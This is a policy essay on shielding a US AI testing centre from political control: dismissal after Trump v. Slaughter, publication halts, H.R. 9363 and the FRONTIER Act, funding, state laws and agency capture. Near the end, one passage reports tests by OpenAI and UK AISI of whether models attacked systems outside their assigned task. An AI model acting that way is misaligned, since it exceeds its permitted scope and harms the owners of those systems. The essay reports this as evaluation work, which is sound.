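The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) sets out the fullest recent argument for presidential control. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that when one president is responsible for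 the executive branch, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also thought that an agency protected from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress, so the protection only changes which politicians influence it.

His argument works well for a testing centre's priorities. The scientists might want to spend a year studying whether models discriminate against job applicants, while a president who campaigned on national security wants them to study hacking. Either would be a reasonable use of a small budget, but only the president's party has to defend the choice at an election.

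Security officials can make a separate case for secrecy and a single chain of command. If testers find that a new model can break into the software that runs power stations, the power companies need time to fix that software before attackers learn of the weakness. The officials who warn those companies, watch foreign hackers and negotiate with the developer have to act together, and a centre that publishes on its own timetable could disrupt their work. Independent security researchers already accept some secrecy to allow time for repairs. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public.

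A body may also gain from being close to the head of government. In June 2026 the American centre was still formally at some distance from the White House, and its tests of Anthropic's models seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict those models. Britain moved its institute into the department that supports the prime minister, promised it more money and let it go on publishing. A testing body can therefore be close to the head of government and still publish, although in Britain this depended on ministers who wanted the institute to do so.

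Critics of the American arrangement want experts to be more independent of politics. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues in the same report that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

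Secrecy is also a problem for Roberts's argument. Voters can blame a president for ignoring a warning only if they know there was one. Members of Congress are deciding whether to double the centre's budget or multiply it by ten, but they cannot see most of what it has found about American models since June.

The case for political control is strong when a leader rejects advice or sets priorities, and much weaker when he decides what the public may learn. A delay in publication to protect power stations is easy to defend if it ends once the companies have made their repairs. Officials announced no end date for the June 2026 publication halt and never gave a public reason for it.

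### How much evidence to wait for

People who agree that evidence should guide AI policy still disagree about how much a government needs before it acts. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to help produce evidence as well as use it. They recommended encouraging tests before release, making large companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitoring harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, since a company can otherwise close their accounts or sue them. They pointed out that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials put great weight on randomised trials, for instance, while economic policy relies more on theory and forecasts. Several of them had worked on a report for California's governor that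 helped shape the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect some risks altogether. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence until they happen. Companies that might be regulated also hold much of the relevant data. The researchers compared demands for more evidence about AI with the campaigns of tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They proposed 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

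The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because both recommend that governments require or encourage the collection of evidence. The harder disagreement is about what governments should do while that evidence is being collected. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. In this example, a new kind of AI agent has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, the harm will be 20. A precautionary rule would prevent that harm but cause a loss of 1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 6, so the rule is the better choice.

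An immediate, reliable test would be better still, even if it added 0.2 to the loss. The government would then need the rule only 30 per cent of the time, and its expected loss would fall to 0.5. But if the test takes a year, and a dangerous agent has a 10 per cent chance of doing its full harm in that year, the delay adds 0.6. The expected loss is then 1.1, slightly more than the loss from adopting the rule immediately. Waiting for evidence makes sense when testing is quick relative to how soon the harm could occur.

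The calculation can also mislead, because anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify almost any rule. The American swine flu programme of 1976 went wrong partly because experts were too sure of a danger that never came.

If policy should rest on credible evidence, as Bommasani and colleagues argue, a testing body's results must not depend on who holds office, and outsiders need enough detail to check them. Casper and his co-authors give a reason to protect the body's choice of research topics as well. A centre that studies only "demonstrable" risks will find little evidence of other risks, and a leader can then cite that lack as a reason not to act. Neither paper offers much support to a government that wants proof of danger before regulating but keeps its own testers' reports secret.

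### What H.R. 9363 would change

American legislators have discussed a statutory basis more than any other protection. Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence and stop a hostile administration from easily abolishing it. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, since a president cannot repeal a law alone, but how well it would insulate the centre from political influence depends on what the law says.

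Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would do this. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) keeps the centre inside NIST, names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and gives it no power to regulate. Developers would still choose whether to sign testing agreements. The bill would not have prevented most of the changes that the White House or the Commerce Department reportedly made or planned in 2026.

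| Event in 2026 | What the bill provides | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns lost the directorship within days | The commerce secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term or limit on dismissal | No |
| Officials halted model assessments | The director "may" publish evaluations | Only if the director was willing to risk the job |
| The centre's tests had little apparent influence on the restriction of Anthropic's models | The director takes part in White House processes on AI policy and can write directly to the National Security Council | Perhaps |
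| The White House planned to supervise three senior officials | The centre belongs to NIST | A little |
| The centre got a third name | The law sets the name | Yes |

The right to take part in White House discussions is probably the most useful of these provisions. Officials could still ignore the centre's advice, but they could hardly claim that they had never heard it. The bill also sends the centre's publications through NIST's normal internal review "as determined practicable and appropriate by the Director", which is a weak safeguard against White House review.

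The bill's confidentiality clause could create a new obstacle to openness. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and neither the federal government nor any state could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Developers would be more willing to hand over unreleased models on these terms. It is unclear from the text whether a test result counts as information the company provided. If it does, an American developer might be able to block a report about its own model, while a Chinese developer whose model the centre had downloaded could not. The clause might also have stopped the Commerce Department from using the centre's tests to justify June's export restriction.

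The section establishing the centre would expire five years after becoming law. That gives Congress a chance to correct its mistakes, but it also means opponents could let the section lapse without having to repeal it. Carpenter and Lewis's figures suggest that a five-year-old agency is not much safer than a new one.

### The larger bills after the election

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, proposed a much bigger role for the centre in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Under the draft, the commerce secretary would set up the centre directly, and its director would have to collaborate with NIST's laboratories. Transformer reports that the draft would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre might gain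 status from the move, but it would lose some of the protection of NIST's long reputation for neutral measurement.

The draft also gives the centre a job close to regulation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would certify private "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one to audit their compliance. The auditors would need access to company materials and would report to the centre. Large developers are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took over 10²⁶ calculations to train. They would not have to adopt their auditors' recommendations.

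Obernolte and Trahan never got this draft through as a whole. Its three-year ban on some state laws put off most Democrats, and the two representatives turned to smaller bills, including H.R. 9363. They introduced another, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The centre's warnings could then lead to legally binding action, but a politician would still decide whether to act on them.

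The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 in June, but neither the full House nor the Senate seems to have voted on it by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to start again. The FRONTIER Act was also unfinished. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. In November Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

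The new Democratic majorities make hearings and subpoenas much easier but do not guarantee a law. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A modest bill making the centre permanent has better prospects than one giving it new powers, because every Republican who voted in committee supported the modest bill.

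### Money for more than one year

H.R. 9363 authorises $20 million a year, but Congress has to provide the money in separate spending laws, usually every year. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more than $20 million. According to FedScoop, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Sources told Transformer that a procedural ceiling of $20 million had prevented a larger figure. The amount may have stayed at $20 million for both reasons.

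Multi-year funding would give a body some time to recover from a quarrel with legislators. It might have kept the Office of Technology Assessment open for a while after 1995. It also helps with recruitment, since a scientist who takes a large pay cut wants to know that the job will still exist in two years. But nobody cut the American centre's regular budget in 2026, so multi-year funding would not have prevented any of the reported changes to its leadership or publications.

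Guaranteed funding does not protect a body if the person in charge refuses to take the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, without a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment.

H.R. 9363 addresses the recruitment problem more directly by letting the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary. AI companies can offer far more, but the difference might matter less to somebody who plans to stay only two or three years.

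### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until June 2026, Congress could try to protect an agency's leaders by giving them fixed terms and listing the grounds for dismissal. The Supreme Court accepted such limits for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

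The ruling leaves room for exceptions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The court did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and whom a department head can appoint. The director of the testing centre, whom the commerce secretary appoints, might be an inferior officer.

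Roberts also wrote that some bodies have no executive power, such as those that do investigative and informative work to assist Congress. A centre that only tests models and reports the results could claim to be such a body. That claim would be weaker if the centre also licensed auditors, as the Great American AI Act draft proposes, because it would then be applying a law to private companies. Congress may have to choose between giving a testing body more power and protecting its director.

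Even a centre without such powers might fail to qualify.

 

The centre is in the Commerce Department, and the court held that anyone under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable. A body inside Congress would be safer from the president. For example, the head of the Government Accountability Office has a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. But Congress can also close its own expert bodies, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

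A fixed term would have helped Burns only if the law had also limited the grounds for dismissing him. Erika McEntarfer, the labour statistics commissioner, had a four-year term that the president could end at any time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate approval for more appointments. Senators would then vote on appointments but not on dismissals, and posts might stay vacant for longer.

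The service also notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure that Congress sets for agencies. After the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress can probably protect a body's work more securely than it can protect the people who lead it.

### A duty to publish

A legal duty to publish would have been the most direct protection against the halt of June 2026. A law could require the centre to release a summary of every model assessment within, say, 60 days. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they would have to give the full report and their reasons to the relevant committees of Congress. The exception would lapse unless they renewed it. Under such a law, officials could still have kept a hacking method secret, but a general instruction to stop publishing would have been illegal.

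Leaders could get round the duty by classifying too much or by keeping the centre from finishing an awkward report. The duty could also make a leader prefer to abolish the centre, as the worked example of delegation showed, so it works best for a body that only the legislature can close. A regular publication schedule also helps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its release dates in advance, so people notice when a report fails to appear.

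H.R. 9363 makes publication optional, but it requires the commerce secretary to send two congressional committees a yearly report on new AI capabilities that might affect national security. Legislators would learn more than they do now, but from the secretary rather than the testers.

### Integrity rules, inspectors and courts

Scientific integrity rules forbid officials to alter or suppress findings for political reasons. Investigators found that NOAA's acting head had broken them after Hurricane Dorian, but he kept his job. The rules are also easy to change when they rest only on agency policy. Trump's May 2025 order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* required agencies to undo the changes made to their integrity policies under Biden. It also put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. Such rules would have given little protection against the publication halt, because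 officials could say that they had delayed the reports for security reasons and altered nothing.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, can demand documents and publish what they find. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. An inspector might have found out who ordered the centre's halt and why, but could not have reversed the order.

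Courts can reverse decisions, as they did over nevirapine and the teenage pregnancy grants. In both cases, somebody had suffered a clear injury and could sue. But leaving a test of an AI model unpublished does not obviously harm any particular person. A legal duty to publish would make a lawsuit easier, because American courts have sometimes let people sue when the government withheld information that a law required it to disclose.

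### Spreading oversight across the states

A president who can silence a federal centre has no such authority over state agencies. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator that will publish yearly reports. Illinois legislators have also addressed frontier AI in SB 315.

Two California bills of 2025 tried to build up private auditing under public supervision. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had some legal protection in lawsuits over harm from its model. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813's weakness is that developers could look for the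 most lenient certifier, so the state would need enough expertise to check the certifiers' work.

States lack the federal government's classified intelligence and have few people who can test a frontier model, but they can try different rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called states "laboratories of democracy" at a debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

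Federal law can override state law, a principle called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules could override parts of laws like Colorado's. Neither the order nor the FTC proposal is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that presidents and the FTC cannot cancel state laws without one.

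Pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since the state's politicians had their own doubts about the old law.

Technology companies have a fair complaint about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, pointed out at the same debate that some states require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Large companies can afford to comply with many different rules more easily than small ones.

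The federal bills deal with this problem in different ways. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Fiefia criticised a three-year pre-emption provision in what Keith calls the Frontier AI Act, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, under which more protective state laws would survive. Somebody would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which is easy when one state allows 15 days to report an incident and another allows 72 hours, but hard when one requires an audit and another a public risk assessment.

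### What insulation can cost

A body protected from political control can end up serving the companies it deals with. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, and it became the model for later independent agencies. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* that the commission had come to depend on the railways for political support, and that it had few other allies because it was independent of the president. An AI testing body faces a similar danger. It gets unreleased models from developers and hires some of its experts from them, and OpenAI has lobbied for its budget. A president who can replace the director can at least break up a relationship that has become too close.

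Protected experts can also be wrong. OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether the same two models attacked systems outside their task, and ranked them in opposite orders, though each test may have been sound for its own scenario. If a body with legal power to block releases relied on one such test, it could keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one through. Outside review and published methods would help correct such mistakes, but protecting a director from dismissal would not.

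Independence also does not ensure that anyone listens to a body's advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, cannot order airlines or regulators to change anything. But the law requires the transportation secretary to answer its safety recommendations in writing within 90 days. A similar rule for AI would have required the commerce secretary to explain how he had used the testing centre's findings when he restricted Anthropic's models.
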